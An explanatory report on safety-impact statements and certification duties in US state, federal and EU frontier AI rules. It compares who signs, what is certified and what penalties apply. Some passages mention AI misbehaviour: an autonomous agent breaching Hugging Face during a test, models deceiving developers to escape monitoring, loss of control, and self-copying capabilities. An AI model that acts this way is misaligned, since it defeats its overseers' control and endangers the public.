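# Safety-impact statements for AI regulations and frontier model rules: what certification can achieve

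## What is a safety-impact statement, and what does it certify?

A safety-impact statement is a signed document in which an official or a company executive states how a rule, or an AI model the rule covers, will probably affect people's safety, and gives the evidence. Governments have asked for similar documents about economic and environmental effects for decades. Under the US Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980, for instance, a federal agency must analyse how a new rule will affect small businesses, unless its head certifies that the economic effect will not be significant for a substantial number of them. To certify something is to formally state, under one's own name, that it is true, with legal consequences for doing so wrongly.

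Even when a rule on powerful AI models is meant solely to prevent a disaster, the agency has to account for the rule's effect on small businesses. Searches in late 2026 found proposals, but no statute, requiring an official to sign a statement of how the rule will change the chance of that disaster. The searches may have missed one.

Some existing duties come close to requiring a safety-impact statement. After Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) assessed the dangers of AI, asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics for the research organisation RAND, but their assessment was not tied to a particular rule. Federal agencies must also evaluate proposed regulations. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) explains that they do this either by weighing benefits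 against costs or by looking for the cheapest way to meet a fixed target. That evaluation can include an estimate of safety, but this falls short of a named person vouching for a proposition.

### Rule statements and developer statements

The term "safety-impact statement" could refer to two different documents. In a rule statement, the authority that issues, changes or repeals a rule describes the effects of doing so. In a developer statement, an AI company describes its own model or its own compliance with the law. A company may know in detail what its tests found without knowing what a law that binds it and all its rivals will achieve.

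The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, has many provisions for developer statements and almost none for rule statements. A developer would have to publish a report with the results of each catastrophic-risk assessment before or when it releases a new model. Large developers would also hire an outside auditor every year, and the very largest would retain a licensed "independent verification organization". Like developer statements, the statements these outsiders sign are about a company and its models.

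A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and would review them every year. The rulemaking section does not require anyone to estimate how much those requirements would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Every two years the Under Secretary would have to decide whether to raise the thresholds for coverage, and to publish the basis for the decision, but that decision is about who the law covers.

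The emergency powers include the nearest thing to a government safety statement. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to give the factual basis in writing. The developer could then contest the order at a hearing where the Secretary bears the burden of justifying it, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). But the finding would address the risk from one model rather than what a rule accomplishes.

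None of this is law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a dispute, still unsettled in late November, over whether the bill should override stricter state laws. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain under divided government.

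### Which models, and which harms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. As a proxy for danger, US state laws and the FRONTIER Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no finding in machine learning shows models above this threshold to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. They cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold. This matters particularly for a rule statement, because an official who wants to say what a rule does for the public has to count the risk from models the rule leaves out.

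In a safety-impact statement, "safety" means the safety of the public. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives a workable definition of risks to society as risks of significant harm to large groups of people. It excludes legal, financial and reputational risks to AI companies.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm from one event or chain of events, but definitions differ on how large the harm must be. The FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also come about in a way the Act lists, such as help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. Phillips-Robins reserves the term for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. That is at least 200,000 times the Act's threshold for deaths and injuries, so "no significant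 catastrophic risk" means very little until the signer says which definition applies. Definitions also differ in the kinds of harm they cover. In a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the EU's Code of Practice covers harmful manipulation but California's SB 53 does not.

A diffuse risk is one that does little harm in each case but a lot in total. Suppose ten million people each lose $200 to scams that an AI model helped write. Their losses total $2 billion, twice the bill's $1 billion threshold for property damage, but if each scam is a separate incident, the total does not count as a catastrophe. A developer could therefore truthfully certify that its model poses no catastrophic risk while this kind of harm continued.

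### The six elements of a certification

Any certification has six elements, and a drafter can hollow it out by weakening one of them:

1. the proposition that the signer asserts;
2. the factual basis, meaning the evidence and reasoning that must accompany it;
3. the signer;
4. the degree of confidence that the law demands before anyone may sign;
5. the reviewer, who can check the claim;
6. the consequence of error.

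Three provisions of the FRONTIER Act show how much these can vary within one bill.

| Element | Auditor's yearly report | Verifier's opinion | Secretary's emergency finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition | Whether the developer substantially complied with its own framework | Whether the developer's corrective actions are adequate | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Factual basis | Audit method and the information reviewed | An assessment report, at least every six months | Written facts and principal reasons; a technical assessment if published methods exist |
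| Signer | Lead auditor | Verifier's lead assessment partner | Secretary of Commerce makes the finding |
| Confidence | Accepted auditing practice | "Professional judgment" | No stated level |
| Reviewer | Under Secretary and Attorney General have access | Under Secretary can order a fresh assessment | Hearing, then federal court |
| Consequence of error | No stated penalty for the auditor | Possible loss of licence | A court can set the order aside |

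With the assessment report, the verifier's lead partner certifies that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the verifier was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the work followed the regulations. A report that finds the model dangerous can meet all of these conditions. The verifier judges the danger in a later document, the signed opinion in the table, which it must deliver within seven days of hearing how the developer plans to respond. There, it must decide whether the mitigation is adequate for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The signer therefore has to assess the benefits too, and the bill gives no number for either the benefits or the risk.

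A narrow scope can also make a certified statement uninformative. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast reports that the breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model. An executive could have signed an accurate certificate that week about the safety of every released model, and it would not have covered the unreleased model involved in the breach.

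The bill prohibits a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement in its published report, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. This clause exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, even if they were mistaken. The developer therefore warrants that it was honest and careful, but not that the model is safe.

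### From "we followed our procedure" to "this rule lowers the risk"

It helps to set three propositions side by side and ask what the signer of each would need to know.

"We followed our procedure" is the easiest claim to verify. An auditor who can read the company's records and interview its staff can usually determine whether it is true. But the claim can be true even if the procedure is poor.

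To certify that "the risk is below X", the signer must know about more than the developer's own operations. The signer must know what the model can do, what strangers will try to do with it, whether the safeguards will hold, and what period the claim covers. The period is easy to forget, but it changes the figure. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, gives the example of an asteroid strike with a yearly chance of one in a million, which becomes about a 5 percent chance of at least one strike over 50,000 years. For AI, the yearly figure is itself in dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote in 2025 that researchers were still unsure how to measure the dangerous properties of models, and even which properties should cause alarm.

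Claiming that "this rule lowers the risk by Y" requires an impact assessment, which compares the expected effects of an action, and of its alternatives, with a baseline. The baseline is what we would expect to happen without the action. This differs from present conditions because companies change their practices for their own reasons and other governments pass laws. If a rule requires tests that every covered company already runs and would keep running anyway, the tests themselves don't lower the risk relative to the baseline, however valuable they are.

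An invented example shows why this third proposition is so demanding. Suppose an official estimates that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 4 in 1,000 without a rule and 3 in 1,000 with it, so the rule lowers the risk by 1 in 1,000. If the true risk with the rule is a third higher than estimated, at 4 in 1,000, that whole reduction disappears. If the same mistake doubled both estimates, the official would still be right that the rule helps, and wrong only about how much. But the official can't be sure that both estimates share the same error, and once the rule is made, can't observe what would have happened without it.

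A rule statement therefore requires more knowledge than either kind of developer statement. The verifier's opinion in the FRONTIER Act extends to the second proposition, in qualitative form, but nobody has to sign the third.

### Why require such statements, and why not

Phillips-Robins argues for written justification because he thinks giving reasons improves decisions. He proposes that each relevant agency send the White House a yearly plan with expert estimates of the probability and size of the extreme risks in its field. He draws on the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, who has written that a duty to explain can also constrain officials and make them accountable. He expects an agency that must defend its choices in numbers and words to think them through in more detail and consult outside experts more closely. This prediction is plausible, though officials can also meet the duty with boilerplate.

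In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers John and MacAskill propose "posterity impact statements" for legislation with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years. They hope the statements will both gather information about the long run and make someone politically liable for the forecast. Their precedent is a 2020 British bill that would have required a public body proposing a policy change to publish either an assessment of the change's effect on future generations or its reasons for not making one. That is close to a rule statement, since the body describes the effects of its own act.

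Another argument for safety-impact statements is that an agency's comparison is lopsided if it must count a rule's costs to firms but may leave out the disaster the rule could avert. In 2022, Phillips-Robins knew of no public regulatory assessment that tried to calculate the value of regulating hostile or misaligned AI, or of mitigating pandemics. Livermore adds that the harm from government inaction falls on a broad and poorly organised public, whereas industry can lobby against the costs of a rule.

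The case for developer statements is more modest. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the chief task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to help the public and policymakers understand the risks. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point because it holds developers to their safety commitments and because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Both arguments support publishing what companies do and find, but neither depends on an executive signing a conclusion about the level of risk.

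The economists John Kay and Mervyn King object to the false precision of describing pandemics, nuclear annihilation or subjection to robots in terms of probabilities, which they say is "to mislead ourselves and others". Phillips-Robins quotes them at length but disagrees, and replies with Milton Friedman's argument that people who refuse to name a probability still act as if they had one, because they must decide. A regulator who does nothing has likewise made a bet. The reply seems right, but it only supports using a rough number to choose between policies. Someone who signs a certification declares that the number, or a proposition that rests on it, is true. One can therefore fully accept Friedman's point and still think that no honest official should sign.

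Signing a statement can also protect the signer from liability. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier would be immune from suits over losses from a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception would be death or serious injury from wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that complied with its obligations under the bill and the applicable rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Presumably few firms would take on the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. The verifier could still lose its licence for missing a failure, but its signature would make it harder for injured people to win in court.

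Livermore favours weighing catastrophic risks by cost and benefit, but he worries about delay and obstruction. He argues that the procedural duties of American administrative law begin when an agency acts and hardly apply when it does nothing. Each further analysis takes time and gives a court another place to find a flaw. A duty to certify safety effects would likewise burden only officials who propose AI rules. Extending the duty to repeals, as the definition of a rule statement does, partly corrects this, because an agency could not then drop a safeguard without certifying the safety effects. The duty would still not apply when an agency never proposes a rule.

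Much also depends on who enforces the duty. A contributor to *Evaluation of Longtermist Institutional Reform*, a discussion of John and MacAskill's proposals, would move enforcement of posterity impact statements from the courts to one identifiable agency, whose head the government could dismiss for unreasonable judgments. Livermore proposes that the White House office that reviews regulations should survey catastrophic risks across the government and look for measures whose benefits justify their costs, whether or not an agency has proposed them.

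## What must developers of frontier models already state and sign?

In August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required a senior executive to sign a yearly safety statement. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that require developers to publish a good deal of information about their models' risks, but no executive has to sign any of it.

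### SB 1047 and the perjury clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train, along with expensive modifications of them. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, caused either by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity counted too.

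The California Legislature's draft bill of 5 June 2024 required developers to make three kinds of certification under penalty of perjury. Every year, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to certify that the company complied with the bill's safety requirements. A developer could avoid most of those requirements by claiming a "limited duty exemption" before training a model, but had to certify its grounds for the claim. If it trained a model without an exemption, it had to test the model's capabilities, decide whether an exemption now applied, and certify its compliance along with the test methods and results.

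The exemption depended on how dangerous the model was, so a developer claiming it had to certify a finding about risk. The developer needed "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. The draft let the developer make this claim before there was a model to test, relying instead on a comparison with another model. A model qualified if it was no more capable in general than one that manifestly lacked hazardous capabilities.

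Several provisions made this less daunting than it sounds. "Reasonable assurance" did not mean full or even practical certainty. A developer that made a good-faith error before training still complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the full requirements. Developers did not have to foresee risks that nobody had discovered, but an exemption was unreasonable if it was wrong because the developer had overlooked a risk, or a weakness in its tests, that a developer of a comparable model or the National Institute of Standards and Technology had already identified.

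In a June 2024 letter, the startup accelerator Y Combinator argued that developers could go to jail merely for failing to anticipate how others would misuse their software. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied in an open letter that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake would not be a crime.

California's Penal Code mostly supports Wiener. Section 118 defines perjury as wilfully stating as true a material matter that one knows to be false. But section 125 treats an unqualified statement of something one does not know to be true as equivalent to a statement one knows to be false. An officer who certified flatly that a model had no hazardous capability could therefore have been taking a real legal risk, since nobody had a test that could establish this. It would have been much safer to certify that the company had run certain tests and found no such capability.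 The founders were wrong that failing to anticipate misuse would be perjury, but they had reason to worry about what a signer could honestly claim to know.

Wiener dropped the perjury clause in August 2024, and the bill that reached the governor required a "statement of compliance" instead. Under Section 22603 of the California Legislature's final text, the chief technology officer or a more senior corporate officer had to sign the statement, and the developer had to send it to the state Attorney General every year while the model remained in commercial or public use. The first statement was due within 30 days after the developer released the model or began using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, so people could have been using a model for a month before any officer signed a statement.

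The statement needed at least three parts:

- an assessment of the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause or materially enable, and how large they could be;
- an assessment of the risk that the developer's safety protocol would fail to prevent those harms even if everyone followed it;
- a description of how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials the officer reviewed, the tests behind the statement, and contact details for any third parties the company relied on.

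The third part is unusual because executives rarely check such things in person. A description of what the officer read would have shown an investigator how much of the work the officer had left to others. The bill also required the developer to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them, so others could have checked the facts behind the statement.

The statement also covered risk, although its title mentioned only compliance. Section 22603 prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. An officer who signed that the company complied with the whole section therefore also signed that the released model posed no such risk. A drafter can turn a certificate of compliance into a risk finding by making acceptable risk one of the requirements, though the signer may not notice the difference until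 something goes wrong.

The consequences of error were weaker than the founders feared. The Attorney General could seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. If that computing cost $100 million, the limits would be $10 million and $30 million. But these penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If an investigator caught a false statement before any such harm or threat arose, the Attorney General could seek a court order but probably not this penalty.

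### What California, New York and Illinois require

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts. Wiener's next bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), sought to carry out their recommendations. An analysis for the California State Assembly called it much narrower than SB 1047 and its approach "very light-touch". Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

New York and Illinois followed California's text closely. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the earlier text entirely. Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety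 Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*.

All three laws require a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A "large" frontier developer, meaning one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its own safety framework. A system card or model card, which developers already publish, meets this requirement if it has the required contents.

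A large developer must write a safety framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become dangerous, the measures the company will then take, and the security of unreleased models. The developer must publish the framework and comply with it. But the developer sets the thresholds itself, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

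Two developers could test equally capable models against different thresholds and truthfully report different results, which limits what a reader can learn from their reports. The California Legislature wanted "standardized, and objective" reporting because companies' voluntary disclosures were inconsistent. The laws also require only summaries of the assessments, whereas SB 1047 would have required a record that outsiders could use to repeat the tests.

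A developer must publish a report only when it makes a model available to others. For models used only internally, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, and all three states exempt them from public-records requests. They are the part of these laws most relevant to unreleased models like the one in the Hugging Face breach.

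| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk results in public report | Large developers, at or before deployment | Same | Same, in machine-readable form |
| Internal-use summaries | Quarterly, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Quarterly, or on a schedule the state office agrees to | Quarterly, or on a schedule the state agency agrees to |
| Executive who must sign | None | None | None |
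| What anyone certifies | Neither compliance nor a risk finding | Neither | An outside auditor certifies audit results on compliance |
| False or misleading statements | Banned if material | Same | Same |
| Exception | Good faith and reasonable in the circumstances | Same | Same |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
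| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration in 2027; framework and audit in 2028 |

New York and Illinois also require a large developer to have a current "disclosure statement" on file before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement is a registration form that lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but nothing about the danger of its models. New York requires renewal every two years and Illinois every year, and each state can charge $1,000 for every day a developer fails to file the form or to correct false information in it.

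A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act, and may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It is unclear whether the office could use that power to require an executive's signature.

The nearest thing to a signature in these laws is a ban on false statements. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it is following its framework. The ban is not limited to the documents the laws require, so it seems to cover press releases and conference talks too. It could also apply to a company that exaggerated the danger of its model to impress investors.

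In one respect the ban is stricter than the perjury clause in SB 1047 would have been. Perjury depends on what the speaker knew or claimed to know. Under the three state laws, a statement can be unlawful even if the developer believed it, because the exception only covers statements that are both reasonable and made in good faith. However, the company pays the penalty, and no individual has to sign the statement.

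Suppose a developer's report states that its model gives no meaningful help with building a biological weapon. If the company had unpublished test results that showed otherwise, the statement is false and the exception does not apply. If it tested thoroughly and a new way of prompting the model later revealed the danger, the exception probably does apply. The case is harder if the company believed its results but never tried a method that its competitors used routinely. The June draft of SB 1047 covered this case by holding developers responsible for weaknesses that others had already found. The state laws leave a court to decide what was "reasonable under the circumstances".

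A developer can also reduce its exposure by giving less detail. A statement such as "We assessed the model for biological risk and judged our safeguards adequate" is harder to prove false than one that gives the test, the score and the threshold. The duty to summarise results limits this, but none of the three laws specifies how detailed a summary must be.

The penalties have a larger gap. In all three states, the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer, but the civil penalty for breaking it applies only to large ones. A well-funded laboratory that has trained a frontier model and earned $100 million last year would publish the basic report without any risk results. If it lied about the danger of its model, these penalty clauses would not apply, though other laws, such as those on consumer fraud, might.

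These penalties are small for large developers. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company that qualifies as large, and the $3 million maximum for repeat violations in New York and Illinois is at most 0.6 percent. Several false statements could count as several violations, raising the total. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and the New York and Illinois acts create no right for private citizens to sue.

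Developers must also report certain incidents. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and all three shorten this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description. These reports could later show whether a company's earlier statements about its models were accurate, but the definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Theft of a model, or loss of control over one, counts only if it leads to death or injury or contributes to a catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts even if no one is injured, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

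### The European Union's model reports

The EU requires more reasoning from developers. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's chapter on safety and security applies to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes such risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

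A company that signs this chapter agrees to give the EU's AI Office a model report by the time it puts a model on the market. In the report, the company must explain why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The American state laws impose neither duty. A developer in California reports what its assessments found, and a reader has to infer from the model's release that the company considered the risk acceptable.

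The company itself decides that the risk is acceptable and argues for that finding in the model report. The AI Office can question the report but does not have to approve it before the model is released. Under the Code, companies also assign responsibility for systemic risk to particular levels of management, but no named executive has to personally certify the conclusion.

Under the Act, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent violations, including giving incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, or 200 times the largest penalty for a single violation in New York or Illinois. It is unclear how often the Commission would impose a fine close to the maximum.

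### Federal commitments and proposals

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so it creates no legally binding certification of compliance or risk.

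The FRONTIER Act would create binding duties if Congress passed it. Its sponsors introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it that day to its committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). LegiScan listed no further action as of early September.

Under the bill, outsiders would do the certifying. The auditor would cover compliance, and the verification organisation would cover risk. The developer's own report resembles the one in the state laws, but the government would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company would have less freedom to choose an easy standard and truthfully report meeting it.

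The U.S. House of Representatives text of the bill also defines large developers differently, as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. The well-funded laboratory with $100 million in revenue would qualify if it had spent that much, and would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. Only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would need the verification organisation's opinion on risk. This approach seems to match the danger better, since the cost of building a model is a better guide to its likely capabilities than the company's sales are.

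The federal definition of a safety incident is also wider. It would include unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt.

The bill's ban on false statements is narrower than the states' bans, though. It covers only inaccuracies that a developer knowingly includes in its published report, whereas the state laws also cover careless statements and, apparently, statements made elsewhere. But the federal penalty could be much larger because it accrues daily. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the US Attorney General and any state Attorneys General who opt in could enforce the bill's penalties for developers' violations. If Congress passed the bill in a form that displaced the state bans, a developer would face a larger penalty for lying in its report and possibly none for a careless false statement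 in a press release.

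## What have AI rules said about their own expected effects?

Governments that ask AI developers to describe the risks of their models often have to describe the effects of their own rules as well. Since 2021, officials and consultants in the United States, the EU and the UK have estimated hours of paperwork, lost sales and the cost of new regulators. They have said much less about how much harm a rule would prevent, or how much might result from starting it late.

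### Hours of paperwork

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies building the largest AI models report to its Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter, as a 2023 executive order by President Biden had directed. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) would have required a company to notify the bureau if it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to do so within six months. Anyone acquiring a very large computing cluster would also have had to notify the bureau. The bureau would then have asked about training plans, the security of model weights and the results of red-team tests, which attack a model to find its flaws.

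The bureau justified the rule mainly by national defence needs, but also by public safety. It wanted to see tests of whether a model could help non-state actors obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. It argued that with this information the government could decide whether it needed to counter dangerous capabilities or step in to prevent theft and misuse.

The bureau estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It did not explain how it arrived at 5,000 hours or convert them into dollars. It also did not give even a rough estimate of the rule's effect on safety. Such an estimate would have been hard to make, because a reporting rule prevents harm only if officials learn something they would otherwise have missed and then act on it in time. But the bureau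 could at least have said how likely it thought officials were to do so.

The department's Chief Counsel for Regulation certified that the rule would not have a significant impact on a substantial number of small entities, because only well-resourced technology companies could afford so much computing. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* warned that informal contributors to open-source projects might struggle to report who owns a model and how they protect it. But volunteers are unlikely to have that much computing power, so the certification was probably true. It was unrelated to the government's reasons for wanting the reports.

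The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the department that its total of 5,000 hours was much too low. Rinehart calculated in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, that 15 companies sharing those hours equally would each spend 333 hours a year. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company told a trade publication that compliance could cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. At $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers in a Californian cost estimate, 5,000 hours comes to about $503,000 for all the companies together. The bureau could have checked its estimate by asking developers how long they took to answer the mandatory survey it sent them on these subjects in January 2024.

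President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the rule. The rule was still a proposal when Rinehart wrote about it that March. The bureau's power to demand the information came from the Defense Production Act, which the revocation did not change.

California commissioned a much more detailed cost estimate for rules under its consumer privacy law. Some of the rules require a business that uses software to make significant decisions about people, such as whether they get a loan or a job, to tell them and let them opt out. Others require a business to assess the privacy risks of how it handles personal information, and to stop handling it that way if the risks outweigh the benefits. The business must also send the state a certification and a short version of the assessment every year. Thousands of ordinary businesses would therefore submit something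 close to a developer statement, though about privacy.

The estimate is based on each business needing 120 hours for its first year of risk assessment, at an average wage of $56.40, or $6,768 in all. The economists did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the privacy law would have to do one, so they averaged the costs if a quarter, half or all of them did ($89 million, $177 million and $354 million) to get $207 million. For automated decisions, they assumed 240 to 360 hours of programmers' time per business and estimated a first-year cost of $835 million. They expected each later year to cost 15 to 30 percent as much as the first.

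Rinehart objects to the averaging, and he is right that the mean of three guesses is a weak forecast. He would instead assume that all 52,326 businesses have to comply. That number seems too high for the risk assessments, which a business needs only if its use of personal information poses a significant risk to privacy. His objection to the wages is stronger, because many small firms would have to hire consultants, and at $148 an hour the first year would cost $17,760.

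But his ten-year totals appear to be about ten times too large. Using the state's figures, he puts the cost of the risk-assessment rules at $4 billion to $7 billion over ten years. Those figures are $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each of the next nine, which add up to $486 million to $765 million, and discounting future costs can only lower that total. For automated decisions he gives $18 billion to $28 billion, but the same calculation gives about $2 billion to $3 billion.

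Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play compliance officers and estimate the hours. Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours for the first year of risk assessment, but they presumably had no better data than the economists did. The more useful evidence in his article is a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork and found that 76 did not convert hours into dollars. One estimate was as much as $270 million too low, and another was more than 12 million hours too high.

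Paperwork is about the easiest effect of a rule to measure, yet agencies' estimates of it are still badly wrong. Agencies publish them anyway, because the law requires it and a rough number is often better than none. It would be inconsistent to accept these estimates but reject a safety estimate merely because it is rough.

### Lost sales and uncounted harm

In March 2023 the consultancy Frontier Economics tried to model the wider effects of AI regulation for the UK government. Its report, *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance*, compares two possible regimes with a baseline of no new AI rules. Under one, a new central regulator would ban some systems and require checks on high-risk ones before launch. Under the other, existing regulators would cover AI in their own sectors, and firms would assess themselves.

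The consultants estimated the costs in detail. They put the central regulator's set-up cost at £38 million and its running cost, with 500 staff at about £100,000 each, at roughly £50 million a year. To estimate how much regulation would unsettle investors, they used an index that tracks news articles about policy uncertainty, which had risen 0.19 points in the month the EU's data protection law took effect. They assumed that a central AI regulator would cause the same rise and the sectoral approach about half of it. An earlier academic study had found that a one-point rise lowers smaller firms' investment rate by 4.7 percentage points. The consultants therefore calculated that the central regulator would lower the rate by about 0.9 percentage points for two years, from a baseline of 13 to 16 percent, and used that drop to estimate the lost revenue.

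They declined to do the same for harm, concluding that nobody could yet estimate how many harmful outcomes regulation would prevent or what preventing them was worth. They did offer an illustration based on an earlier study, which put the cost of workplace discrimination in the UK at £127 billion. If AI caused 1 percent of this, and regulation made a discriminatory outcome 10 percent less likely, the benefit would be £127 million, which they rounded to about £100 million.

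The 1 percent and the 10 percent are hypothetical. But the assumption that sectoral rules would cause half as much uncertainty was also a judgement, based on conversations with a few AI firms, one regulator and two experts. The consultants accepted guesses about costs that they would not accept about benefits, although they had better evidence on costs to start from, because one can observe what happens to investment after a new law but not the discrimination that the law prevented.

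This distorts the results. In the model, bans reduce AI revenue more than any other measure. When a rule removes a product from the market, the model subtracts the revenue but adds nothing for the harm prevented, so a ban that removed only dangerous products would look like a pure loss. The only public benefit the consultants quantified was greater trust in AI, which they measured by how much more AI people would buy.

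Frontier Economics found that the sectoral approach would cost the industry less, but it could not say which approach would prevent more harm. It acknowledged this and warned readers not to rely on the numbers alone. A minister who looked only at the totals would have picked the cheaper approach without knowing whether it was less safe.

### Duties the EU did not assess

The European Commission published an impact assessment with its proposal for the AI Act in 2021. It estimated that the Act would cost providers of "high-risk" systems at most €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million to verify that they complied. High-risk systems are those used in settings where AI could endanger people's health, safety or rights, such as law enforcement, cars or toys. The Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), written to support changes to the Act, repeats these main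 cost figures.

The 2021 assessment gave no figures for the Act's effect on safety. The Commission concluded that the Act would minimise the risk of death and injury by filling gaps in the law on AI embedded in products. It also expected the Act to strengthen fundamental rights and reduce unintended discrimination.

The cost estimate assumed that harmonised standards, which tell companies in technical detail how to comply, would be ready in time, but they were late. By 2025 staff thought that costs would be about a third higher without the standards, which would raise the upper estimate from €600 million a year to roughly €800 million. Anyone certifying the original figure would have needed to state that assumption with it.

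The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, also added a duty to the proposal before it became law. Companies had to make sure their staff understood AI well enough, which the Act calls "AI literacy". Commission staff acknowledged in 2025 that the impact assessment had not covered this duty because it was not in the original proposal.

The duties on general-purpose models, the part of the Act that applies to frontier developers, require a developer to explain to the AI Office why its risks are acceptable. But the Commission cannot have assessed the effects of these duties when it proposed the Act, because they too were added after its assessment. Parliament and the Council can assess their own major amendments but do not have to, and it is unclear whether either did so here.

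### What delay saves, and what it might cost

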